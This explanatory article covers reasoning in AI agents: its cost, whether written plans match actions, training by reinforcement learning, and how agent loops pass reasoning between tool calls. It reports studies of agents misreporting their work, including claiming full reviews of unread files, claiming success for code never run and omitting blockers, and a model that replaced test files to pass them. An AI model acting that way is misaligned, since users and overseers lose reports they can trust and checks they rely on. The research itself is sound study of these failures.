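Output rises from a third of the bill to about two thirds. The actual figure depends on how much the model reasons at each step, and reasoning could offset some of its own cost if it leads to fewer steps or fewer failed attempts.

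Reasoning also adds delay, because the model generates it one token at a time before acting. At 100 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call take ten seconds, or more than three minutes over 20 calls. Hiding the reasoning lets the visible answer start sooner, since the server doesn't have to send the hidden text first, but the model still has to generate the reasoning.

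## When the written plan and the action disagree

Written reasoning takes tokens and time, but it seems to give people a readable account of why an agent acted as it did. That account can be wrong in three ways.

A model can write a sound plan and then act against it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and write down their chance of winning, the pot odds (the lowest chance of winning at which matching a bet pays off) and a rule for comparing them. One model put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than five points, but it only matched the bet.

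An action can also match the plan even though the plan did not cause it. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the prompt mentions that a professor favors B. If the model writes a plausible argument for B that leaves out the professor, the argument agrees with the answer but isn't the reason for it.

An agent's final report can misdescribe its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing a database setup, although the routine it had written discarded every database command.

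Faithfulness is how closely written reasoning reflects what determined the output. By this definition, only the professor example concerns faithfulness, but some researchers, including Wang, use the word more broadly.

### Why nothing forces the texts to agree

Let x be the context, z the plan, a the action, o its result and r the closing report. A language model generates the plan, the action and the report one after another, using the probabilities

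p(z | x), then p(a | x, z), then p(r | x, z, a, o)

The plan z affects the probability of each possible action but doesn't rule any out. After "I should check the fridge", the command to go to the fridge is probably the most likely continuation, but the model can still output a different command.

The action also depends on x, which contains the task and everything that has happened so far. If x alone makes the action likely, the probability p(a | x, z) may be about the same whatever the plan z is. The plan and the action can then agree every time because both follow from x, even though deleting the plan would not change the action.

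When the model writes the report, its context normally includes a record of what it did, but generating text doesn't involve checking each sentence against that record. "All tests pass" can be a likely ending even if the tests never ran. Training can make agreement more likely at each of these points, but it can't guarantee it.

### Actions that do not follow from the plan

Verma and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this gap by counting how often the action after a thought was invalid in ALFWorld, a game of household chores. The rate was 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. They concluded that the models could not put their thoughts into practice.

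An invalid action can still follow the plan, as when a model plans to take an apple from the fridge and types the command while the fridge is closed. An action contradicts the plan when the model does something else, such as walking to the sofa after planning to check the fridge, even if the command works. Many of the thoughts listed every possible location as the next place to visit, so almost any move would have matched them.

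The figure for Haiku probably reflects formatting more than planning, because Verma and colleagues also report that the model did not produce correctly worded commands in any game. They do not report how often actions were invalid when they did not follow a thought, so it is unclear whether thoughts made invalid actions more or less common.

A better measure compares the meaning of the plan with the action. *Diagnosing with Insights* defines an "action mismatch" as an action that does not fit the purpose stated in the preceding reasoning step, and lets a language model judge the fit. The judgment also depends on whether the action advances the task. This brings back part of the problem with using invalid actions as a measure, because an action can follow a bad plan exactly and still fail to advance the task.

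Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, avoided this by scoring the reasoning and the action separately. They tested agents that operate phone apps from screenshots, using datasets that record the correct action at each step. One score is the share of steps on which the agent's action was correct. The other is the share on which the action implied by its reasoning was correct. Two kinds of disagreement are possible:

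- In an execution gap, the reasoning points to the correct action but the agent does something else.
- In a reasoning gap, the agent takes the correct action although its reasoning points to a different one.

Steps where both the reasoning and the action are correct count towards both scores, so the reasoning score minus the action score equals the rate of execution gaps (correct reasoning, wrong action) minus the rate of reasoning gaps (wrong reasoning, correct action). The reasoning score was higher in 14 of 18 pairings of model and dataset, so execution gaps were usually more common than reasoning gaps. Execution gaps became rarer as models grew, but even models with 72 billion parameters had them on more than 10% of steps in one dataset.

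Some of these gaps may not be real contradictions. An agent that tries to tap a button but misses has an execution gap, and such misses are especially likely on unfamiliar screens. The researchers used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the phone agents under test, to work out which action the reasoning implied. They also gave it the screenshot, so it could have filled in the right action when the reasoning was vague. They checked its judgements against human labels but discarded cases where the two annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

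Wang's poker study shows how much the method can matter. The models had to end their reasoning with a line stating their decision, such as "call" or "raise", and then give the command that carried it out. Wang compared the command both with this line and with a decision that a simple program extracted from the free text.

| Model | Mismatch with decision extracted from free text (%) | Mismatch with explicit decision line (%) |
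|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too little text to measure | 1.4 |

Free text often mentions several options, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program frequently picked the wrong one. Most of the apparent mismatch therefore came from the measurement. Still, a model that has just written "raise" only has to repeat the word, so the low rates don't show that it would follow a plan written ten steps earlier. Even a 1.4% mismatch rate per decision gives about a 25% chance of at least one mismatch in 20 independent decisions.

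The larger gap was between the reasoning and the stated decision. Wang counted a rule as misapplied when the model's estimates were reasonable but its decision broke the rule it had just written, as in the example with the 42% chance of winning. This happened in 11.3% of Haiku's decisions and 3.1% of those by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason. In 217 of Haiku's 218 cases, the rule called for a raise and the model chose a more cautious action, often citing a "marginal" hand. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. So at least part of the problem was a tendency towards caution that the prompt could change, rather than an inability to compare two numbers.

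Training a model to reason also seems to help it act on its judgement about when to use a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models recognize that a task requires an outside tool and whether they then call it. Its "directional gap" is the percentage of cases in which only the judgement was right minus the percentage in which only the action was right. The gap was 42.6 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and 2.0 points for the reasoning version. The gap doesn't directly measure agreement, because it would also be near zero if the two errors were equally common.

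Some agents assign planning and acting to separate model calls. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how often the planner and the actor disagree about the current state of the environment. With the same model in both roles, the rate was 26.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when they worked from screenshots. The rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, respectively, when the models received the state as structured text, so much of the disagreement probably came from misreading the screen. Of the cases in which the actor followed every subgoal, 82.9% still contained at least one disagreement about the state.

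### Testing whether the plan caused the action

Agreement between plan and action can't show that the plan had any effect. To find out, researchers change something and run the model again. One method is to alter the reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) writes the answer as a function of the question q and the reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ:

a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ)

The experimenter replaces one step with a step that contradicts it, and the agent then regenerates the later steps and gives a new answer. If the new answer differs from the original more often than answers from unaltered runs differ from each other, the step probably affected the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the altered step, or it may have corrected the error in a later one.

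In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, reworded it and added mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test in ALFWorld and found that false thoughts made unsuitable actions more likely.

The other method is to plant a hint in the prompt, like the professor's opinion. The researcher asks the question with and without the hint, then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where it changed the answer. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out something that affected the result. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports such omissions. In Wang's summary, irrelevant features of the prompt influenced the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

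Those models wrote reasoning because a prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to models trained to reason and found that their reasoning also failed to acknowledge hints that had influenced the answer, so the training did not guarantee a complete explanation.

*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to several families of reasoning models. Claude Sonnet classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of pattern matching and another language model classified 82.6% of the same data that way. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints in which the user favors an answer. This may be because a model can mention the user's opinion in its reasoning without saying that it affected the answer, and a search for certain words may count the mention as an admission.

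*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a companion study in which the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 points. Small differences between studies or models therefore don't mean much. A more robust result, from *Lie to Me*, is that every model family acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often in its reasoning than hints involving a broken rule.

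In *Lie to Me*, the native reasoning often showed awareness of a hint that the visible answer left out. The comparison relied on keywords, so it is better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size. Even so, the omission matters in practice because some companies show users only a summary of the native reasoning, or none of it.

### Tasks that require the reasoning

Hint tests are limited as evidence about agents because a model can copy a hinted answer without using the argument it writes. Reasoning should be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. A model can do only limited computation before each token, so a task with many dependent steps may require it to write down intermediate results and use them later. Many moves in ALFWorld are routine and may not need written reasoning, which could help explain why placebo thoughts did no clear harm to three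 of the four models there.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. In its experiment, an agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file. The first observation lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program switches the lock on a random file and names the file, but doesn't say whether it is now locked. To know the current state, the agent has to combine the original list with all the later changes.

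Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against targeting locked files. When the model reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text it could see. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and changed only the text just before the command. The table shows the percentage of attempts that targeted a locked file.

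| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| Reasoning from a different attempt | 82.1 | 40.0 |
| Correct table of all locks and locations | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Some of these percentages come from fewer than 30 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large for both models. The dots show that extra tokens alone didn't help. The correct table helped much less than the reasoning, even though it contained everything the agent needed to know about the locks. The reasoning apparently recovered those facts and also connected them to a permitted command.

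The strongest test swapped reasoning between two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked copy, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. Qwen3.5-9B went from zero to 41 of 104 pairs. The prompt still contained the evidence that the file was locked, so the models were acting on the substituted reasoning instead of that evidence.

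The results were less consistent when the lock had changed during the task. The swap raised the number of forbidden moves from four to 39 in 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B, but only from seven to 12 in 303 pairs for Qwen3.5-9B. When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The action seemed to depend more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the facts meant to justify it.

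This supports the claim that reasoning can control an agent's actions when a task requires it, at least for two small models from one developer in a simple environment. It doesn't show that the reasoning includes everything that affects those actions. An unmentioned hint could influence the plan, and the swap test would not detect that influence if the agent then followed the plan exactly.

### Reports that misdescribe the work

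Closing reports are easier to check than reasoning, because the agent loop logs every tool call. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of twelve models on five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it chose the scope of its review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model.

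Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they wrote a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
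|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

The two Claude models in the table almost always either admitted a gap or falsely denied it, while Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention it. Counting only false statements would make Grok look much more honest than it does here.

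The researchers planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. Skipping files would cause some of this difference even if the agents admitted it, but the false claim also leaves users unaware that they need to check the rest.

The log shows which files the agents read, but a single language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified their reports. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence of unreliable reports by research agents comes from expert review or a single model judge, with little checking of individual claims against human labels. The gap between what agents read and what they claimed is probably too large to be explained by judging errors, but the exact percentages are less certain.

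Errors in agents' reports mostly make the work sound better than it was. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares final reports with logs on tasks in which coding agents build or improve other agents. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but it had never run that version of the file. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the logs. The sample is small, so the true error rate for such reports could be as high as 13%, but they seem more trustworthy than claims of success.

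*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* likewise found that 69.3% of 339 false or unsupported claims overstated success. All 339 came from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, so they don't show how common such claims are. Users may also be more likely to notice a broken feature than an incorrect technical explanation. One possible cause, according to Smyth and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning can reward work that appears complete to a grader.

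Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", though a model can omit something without intending to deceive. Omissions are also harder to catch than false claims, because every sentence in the report can be true and checking each one against the log would not expose the omission. OpenAI says that added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions.

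Omissions can also do harm before the task ends. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave customer service agents a "think" tool, which works like a ReAct thought except that the customer can't see the text. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a single item, but the system could cancel only the whole order. The agent without the tool explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent that had to think before each step never told the customer about the restriction, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. The thought printed in the paper doesn't mention the restriction either, so the example doesn't show that the agent noticed the problem and kept it private.

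Forced thinking lowered the single-trial success rate in 10 of 15 comparisons across five models and three settings. On the retail tasks, for example, GPT-5's rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6%. To test whether missing information was part of the cause, Li and colleagues inserted the relevant facts into failed conversations just before the customer's last decision. This corrected the agent's next change to the database more often than adding unrelated text or extra private thoughts did. Prompting agents to share such facts also recovered some of the performance lost to forced thinking.

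## How reasoning moved from the prompt into the model's training

In 2022, models prompted with ReAct wrote thoughts between their actions because their prompts contained examples of a person doing so. Most leading models now reason between actions because their developers trained them on tasks where reasoning led to better results. Users can still prompt models to write extra thoughts, but it is no longer clear that this helps.

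### From copied trajectories to rewarded ones

Early training for tool use relied mostly on imitation. For example, Yao and colleagues finetuned small models on ReAct's successful trajectories. Lambert describes Toolformer, a 2023 system that needed no human demonstrations of tool use. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. It then trained on the text with those calls included.

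*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that models that learn by imitation often struggle with tasks unlike their examples. Reinforcement learning lets a model make its own attempts and rewards the ones that work. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) applied this to reasoning on a large scale. Without being prompted to, both wrote a long chain of thought before answering, but they made no tool calls while reasoning.

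*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, early 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models in the same ReAct setup. DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct plans for 94% of planning problems, compared with 20% to 60% for the three ordinary models. But it scored only 16% on a test of calling tools with the right inputs, while the ordinary models scored 83% to 89%. The paper found that R1 tended to make up data when it had no real-time result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another reasoning model, scored 86% on the same test, so not all reasoning models had this weakness.

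OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It trained them to use tools within their chain of thought, according to its function-calling guide for these models. Such a model can reason, run a search, read the result and reason again before it replies. Lambert calls this ReAct's idea "scaled up with RL". By May 2026, models that reason at every step of an agent's work ranged from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to small open ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, according to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). Reasoning between tool calls is known as interleaved thinking.

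### One training step

A common training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. One step works as follows.

1. The software runs the model on a task several times in an agent loop. The choice of tokens is partly random, so the trajectories differ.
2. A program scores the outcome of each trajectory. For bug fixes, MiniMax (2026), in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, uses tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, together with tests that passed before and should still pass.
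3. The software compares each score with the group's average to get a number called the advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average trajectories become more probable and those in below-average trajectories less probable.

If trajectory k has reward rₖ, its advantage is

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

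Suppose the model attempts a task four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt had succeeded, the advantages would have been about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect.

In its simplest form, the change to the weights is proportional to

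Σₖ Σₜ mₜ × Aₖ × ∇ log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ)

Here yₜ is a token of trajectory k, and the term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. In practice, GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

If the search for Milhouse's namesake were one of the successful trajectories, the update would make the model more likely to produce the thoughts and commands in it. The update would exclude the text from Wikipedia because, as Lambert explains, the model should not learn to predict the external system.

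When every attempt at a task gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that this happened for up to 80% of the prompts in their training runs. They skipped prompts that the model had recently answered correctly on every attempt, and updated the weights using only the attempts whose rewards differed most. With these two changes, training reached a similar score 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn ones.

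Another difficulty is that every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt becomes more likely and a good thought in a failed attempt becomes less likely. These errors should partly cancel out over many attempts, but that takes a lot of data when, as Lambert notes, a single reward may cover 100,000 to a million tokens. The method also reinforces cheating that the scoring program fails to catch. In one project Lambert describes, the model sometimes replaced the test files with ones that did nothing.

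### No one writes the thoughts

With reinforcement learning, people no longer need to write out thoughts, because the model generates its own and the reward depends on the result. The model can therefore find ways of reasoning that no one would have thought to demonstrate. Training can also make a false or hard-to-follow thought more likely if the trajectory that contains it succeeds.

Many training runs begin with a round of imitation, often called a cold start, and a model usually writes the examples. In work by He and colleagues, a reasoning model wrote a thought and a piece of Python code for each step of a math problem, while another model that could see a worked solution set the subgoals. The researchers deliberately inserted errors at some steps so that the examples also showed how to recover.

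The reinforcement learning stage scored each step separately instead of waiting for the final answer. The reward was zero if the output broke the required format. Otherwise, it was the similarity between the model's code and the reference code, calculated as twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of the two programs. Two 100-character programs with 80 characters in common would score 0.8. The model could write anything in its thought, since only the action counted. But correct code that differed from the reference could score poorly, so the method still pushed the model to imitate the reference actions.

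Training also replaced ReAct's exemplars as the way to teach a model the conventions of a particular loop. Lambert cites an Nvidia study called Polar that trained the same model on the same tasks in different coding agents. Training in Codex raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 3.8% to 26.4%. In Qwen Code, which the model already knew how to use, the score rose only from 34.6% to 35.2%. Most of the gain in Codex probably came from learning an unfamiliar interface rather than better reasoning.

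### Learning when to call a tool

A model that reasons well does not automatically use tools well. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models difficult math problems, with and without the option to run Python code.

| Model | Accuracy without Python (%) | Accuracy with Python (%) | Python calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
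| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

The two reasoning models scored lower when they could run code, even though they hardly ever ran any. Cheng and colleagues say that ordinary models' scores do not drop as sharply, but the largest drop in their own table is for an ordinary model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

In one counting problem, the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model worked entirely in text and arrived at 75.625, which cannot be a count. It then made its only Python call, using the same wrong assumptions. The code rounded the result down to 75, which hid the error. After training, the model ran code throughout its reasoning and found the correct answer, 88.

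The training began with imitation of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that tends to run many short pieces of code. Cheng and colleagues chose problems on which it did much better with Python than without. When they used only solutions with tool calls, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, because it kept writing programs it could not run and making up their output. Mixing in text-only solutions raised that accuracy to 49.0%.

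The length of the imitation training also mattered. After one pass through the examples, the 30-billion-parameter model called Python often but to little effect. After eight passes its calls were useful, and after 16 it had started to copy the teacher's quirks. Reinforcement learning collapsed when it started from the one-pass or 16-pass version, even though the 16-pass version had scored higher than the eight-pass version beforehand.

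During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded only correct answers, with no bonus for using Python. They chose problems hard enough that reasoning in text alone would often fail. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, matching its much larger teacher.

### How much the new training adds

He and colleagues compared versions of the same model finetuned with and without interleaved thinking, which is similar to comparing ReAct with an action-only prompt. All the versions could run code.

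| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without thinking | 15.0 | 14.2 | 65.6 | 45.6 |
| Imitation with thinking | 38.3 | 25.8 | 70.4 | 68.1 |
| Imitation with thinking, then reinforcement learning | 40.4 | 28.6 | 84.7 | 64.0 |

Most of the gain on both AIME tests came from adding the thinking, before any reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may come from mathematical skill copied from the reasoning model that wrote the examples. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the MATH500 score but lowered the AMC score. It also lowered the AIME 2025 score of the study's other model, Qwen3-4B, from 35.0% to 30.0%. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

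Reinforcement learning adds more in some settings. Lambert reports that this stage raised the scores of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from 55.7 to 82.7 on telecom customer service and from 14.3 to 31.0 on BrowseComp, a web research test, but only from 63.5 to 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows how easily an improvement that comes from the prompt can be credited to training. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of function calling. Adding a few instructions about multi-turn conversations raised the score to 37.2% without any training. After reinforcement learning, the score was 39.4%. The prompt accounts for 14.5 points of the 16.7-point difference between the first and last scores.

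On a second test, ACEBench, the original model scored 65.4% and the model from a second training run, with about 6,000 examples, scored 77.5%, both with the standard prompt. The first run, with 2,600 examples, had reached only 66.0%.

### The "think" tool

The "think" tool came between ReAct's prompted thoughts and interleaved thinking. A developer adds it to the agent's list of tools. As with a ReAct thought, the text the model writes is only added to the context, but the model produces it through an ordinary tool call and usually decides for itself when to do so.

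Anthropic recommended the tool in March 2025, after testing it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench's customer service tasks. Claude already had native reasoning, called extended thinking, but at that time it took place before Claude began its response. The tool let Claude stop partway through a response to reason about new information, such as the result of a database query.

On the airline tasks, Claude succeeded in 37.0% of trials without either kind of reasoning and in 57.0% with the tool and an optimized prompt. The tool without that prompt did better than the baseline but only about as well as extended thinking. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%, a difference of about three tasks out of 115.

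The optimized prompt contained examples of how to reason about airline requests, so the best result still depended on someone writing out thoughts for the model to follow. Anthropic did not test that prompt with extended thinking or without the tool, so the 20-point gain can't show how much the tool contributed or that prompted thoughts are better than native ones.

In a note later added to its post, Anthropic recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved and offers similar benefits with better integration.

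In the later tests, Li and colleagues forced the model to use the tool before every step. The table shows pass^2 (success in both of two trials) as a percentage.

| Model | Retail, no tool | Retail, forced thinking | Airline, no tool | Airline, forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 45.5 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 | 56.2 | 42.7 | 32.0 |
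| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.7 | 46.1 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.6 | 55.7 | 31.3 | 27.3 |

GPT-4.1's retail score fell from 63.48% to 52.46%, while its airline score rose by more than nine points. That fits Anthropic's view that thinking helps more with a complicated policy, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 got worse on the airline tasks. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so even a ten-point change could be chance. The retail results are more convincing because they cover more tasks and four of the five models did worse.

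These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Claude could choose when to think and, in its best result, had examples to follow. They show that requiring a thought before every action, as ReAct did for Wikipedia questions, can make an agent less reliable. Li and colleagues also varied the instructions to encourage more or less thinking, and found that more thinking did not reliably raise scores.

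### Asking a reasoning model to plan more

In its guide for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI advises developers not to ask for more planning before each function call. The models already reason between calls, and OpenAI warns that asking for more reasoning "may actually hurt the performance". The guide gives no measurements to support this warning.

The guide does recommend other detailed instructions, such as listing the order of steps for a refund or telling the model to check that a directory exists before creating a file in it. Examples can also help when a model has trouble filling in a function's inputs. Unlike "plan carefully," these instructions give the model information about the task that it could not get otherwise.

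Some later results support OpenAI's warning. *Second Thought* (2026) tested the effect of longer reasoning on a ReAct agent using SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. With Qwen3.6-Plus, output rose from about 36,500 to 65,600 tokens, while the success rate fell from 52.0% to 48.7%. The effect varied between tasks.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes some ways thinking can cause an agent to make mistakes. One agent did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, although without thinking it had correctly run code. In another case, the agent assumed an answer and searched for confirmation instead of asking a neutral question. It also once decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching.

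Thinking may also help with one part of a task and hurt another. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were better at perception and planning when they thought before each action in simulated physical environments, but worse at precise movements such as alignment and navigation.

### Prompted and native reasoning on the same model

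A fair comparison of the two kinds of reasoning would run one model on the same tasks with no reasoning, with prompted thoughts, with native reasoning, and with both. Anthropic's airline test comes closest, but it did not combine the two and used an early version of native reasoning. Other studies cover parts of the comparison.

*Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain tool-calling loop with a ReAct prompt, using Qwen3.5-9B for both. The ReAct version added worked examples and an instruction to write a thought with every action.

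| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Database questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 40.7 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 34.5 |
| ReAct prompt | 60.7 | 26.7 | 55.8 | 33.5 |

With the ReAct prompt, the model won 30 more of the 150 ALFWorld games, too many to be chance. On the other three tests, the prompt made almost no difference. Even on ALFWorld, the worked examples may have helped more than the thoughts, since earlier models depended strongly on them in that game. The experiment shows that a ReAct prompt can still help a 2026 model, but it does not compare prompted thoughts with native reasoning.

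*ToolSearcher* (2026) compared three models with and without native reasoning on one narrow task, finding the right tools in a large collection. It scored them by F1, which is high only if a model picks most of the right tools and few wrong ones. Switching native reasoning on lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding a written reasoning step to a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also lowered F1, from 0.531 to 0.496, but slightly improved another measure.

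The models that Zhou and colleagues tested include one fairly close pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with native reasoning. Both ran with a ReAct prompt. The newer model wrote correct plans for 91% of problems and the older one for 60%. But the two tied at 31% on HotpotQA, and the newer model won three fewer of the 55 ALFWorld games. The models differ in more than their reasoning, so this is weak evidence that native reasoning helps most when planning is the hard part.

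### Where a prompted thought still helps

Prompted thoughts are most likely to help a model that has no native reasoning or runs with it switched off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved with the think tool when it was not using extended thinking, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason natively, may have improved on airline tasks. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse on retail tasks, so developers need to test the effect on their own tasks.

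A think tool can also be useful inside a larger system. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports on a group of agents that solve visual puzzles. Removing the think tool from one of them lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%. It also cut the cost by 32%, or about 24% per solved puzzle. The tool may have helped simply because the agent generated more tokens before answering.

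Some developers keep the reasoning step but move it into a separate model call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that can first send the conversation to a model without tool access, then add the resulting reasoning to the context of the model that acts. Its designers did this because they found that models with tools tend to act quickly instead of thinking a problem through.

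Developers can also read a prompted thought, whereas companies often hide or summarize native reasoning. Naik and colleagues give this readability as one reason for using ReAct in their 2026 benchmark, where an agent may have to choose from up to 328 tools. They also argue that agents choose tools better when they have to explain each choice, but the *ToolSearcher* results cast doubt on that claim. A readable thought can help a developer spot a misunderstood instruction, but it may leave out what determined the action.

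## How current agent loops carry reasoning between tool calls

A ReAct thought was ordinary text that a person could read or change. Models that reason natively return their reasoning separately from the rest of their output, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't release its full text. A model keeps no state between calls, so the program running the agent now has to send back reasoning that the program's developer can't read in full.

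### One task in a late-2026 agent loop

Anthropic illustrates its API, the interface that programs use to call its models, with a coding agent that must find out why a login test fails after running for an hour. Anthropic shows the request and the step in which the agent edits a file. The other steps here illustrate how such a task would usually go.

1. The program sends the user's request and a list of tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a description and the inputs it takes. There are no worked examples.
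2. The model reasons about where the fault might be, then requests the tool `read_file` with the input `auth.py`. The API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, the tool call in readable form, and a code showing that the model stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The program reads the file. It adds the model's whole reply to the conversation, including the encrypted reasoning, followed by the contents of the file. Then it calls the model again.
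4. The model reasons about what the file contains. It writes a short note for the user, which says that the code for retrying a login never refreshes an expired token and that it will now edit `auth.py`. It then calls `edit_file` with the new text.
5. The program saves the edit and returns a confirmation. The model calls `run_tests`, perhaps after more reasoning.
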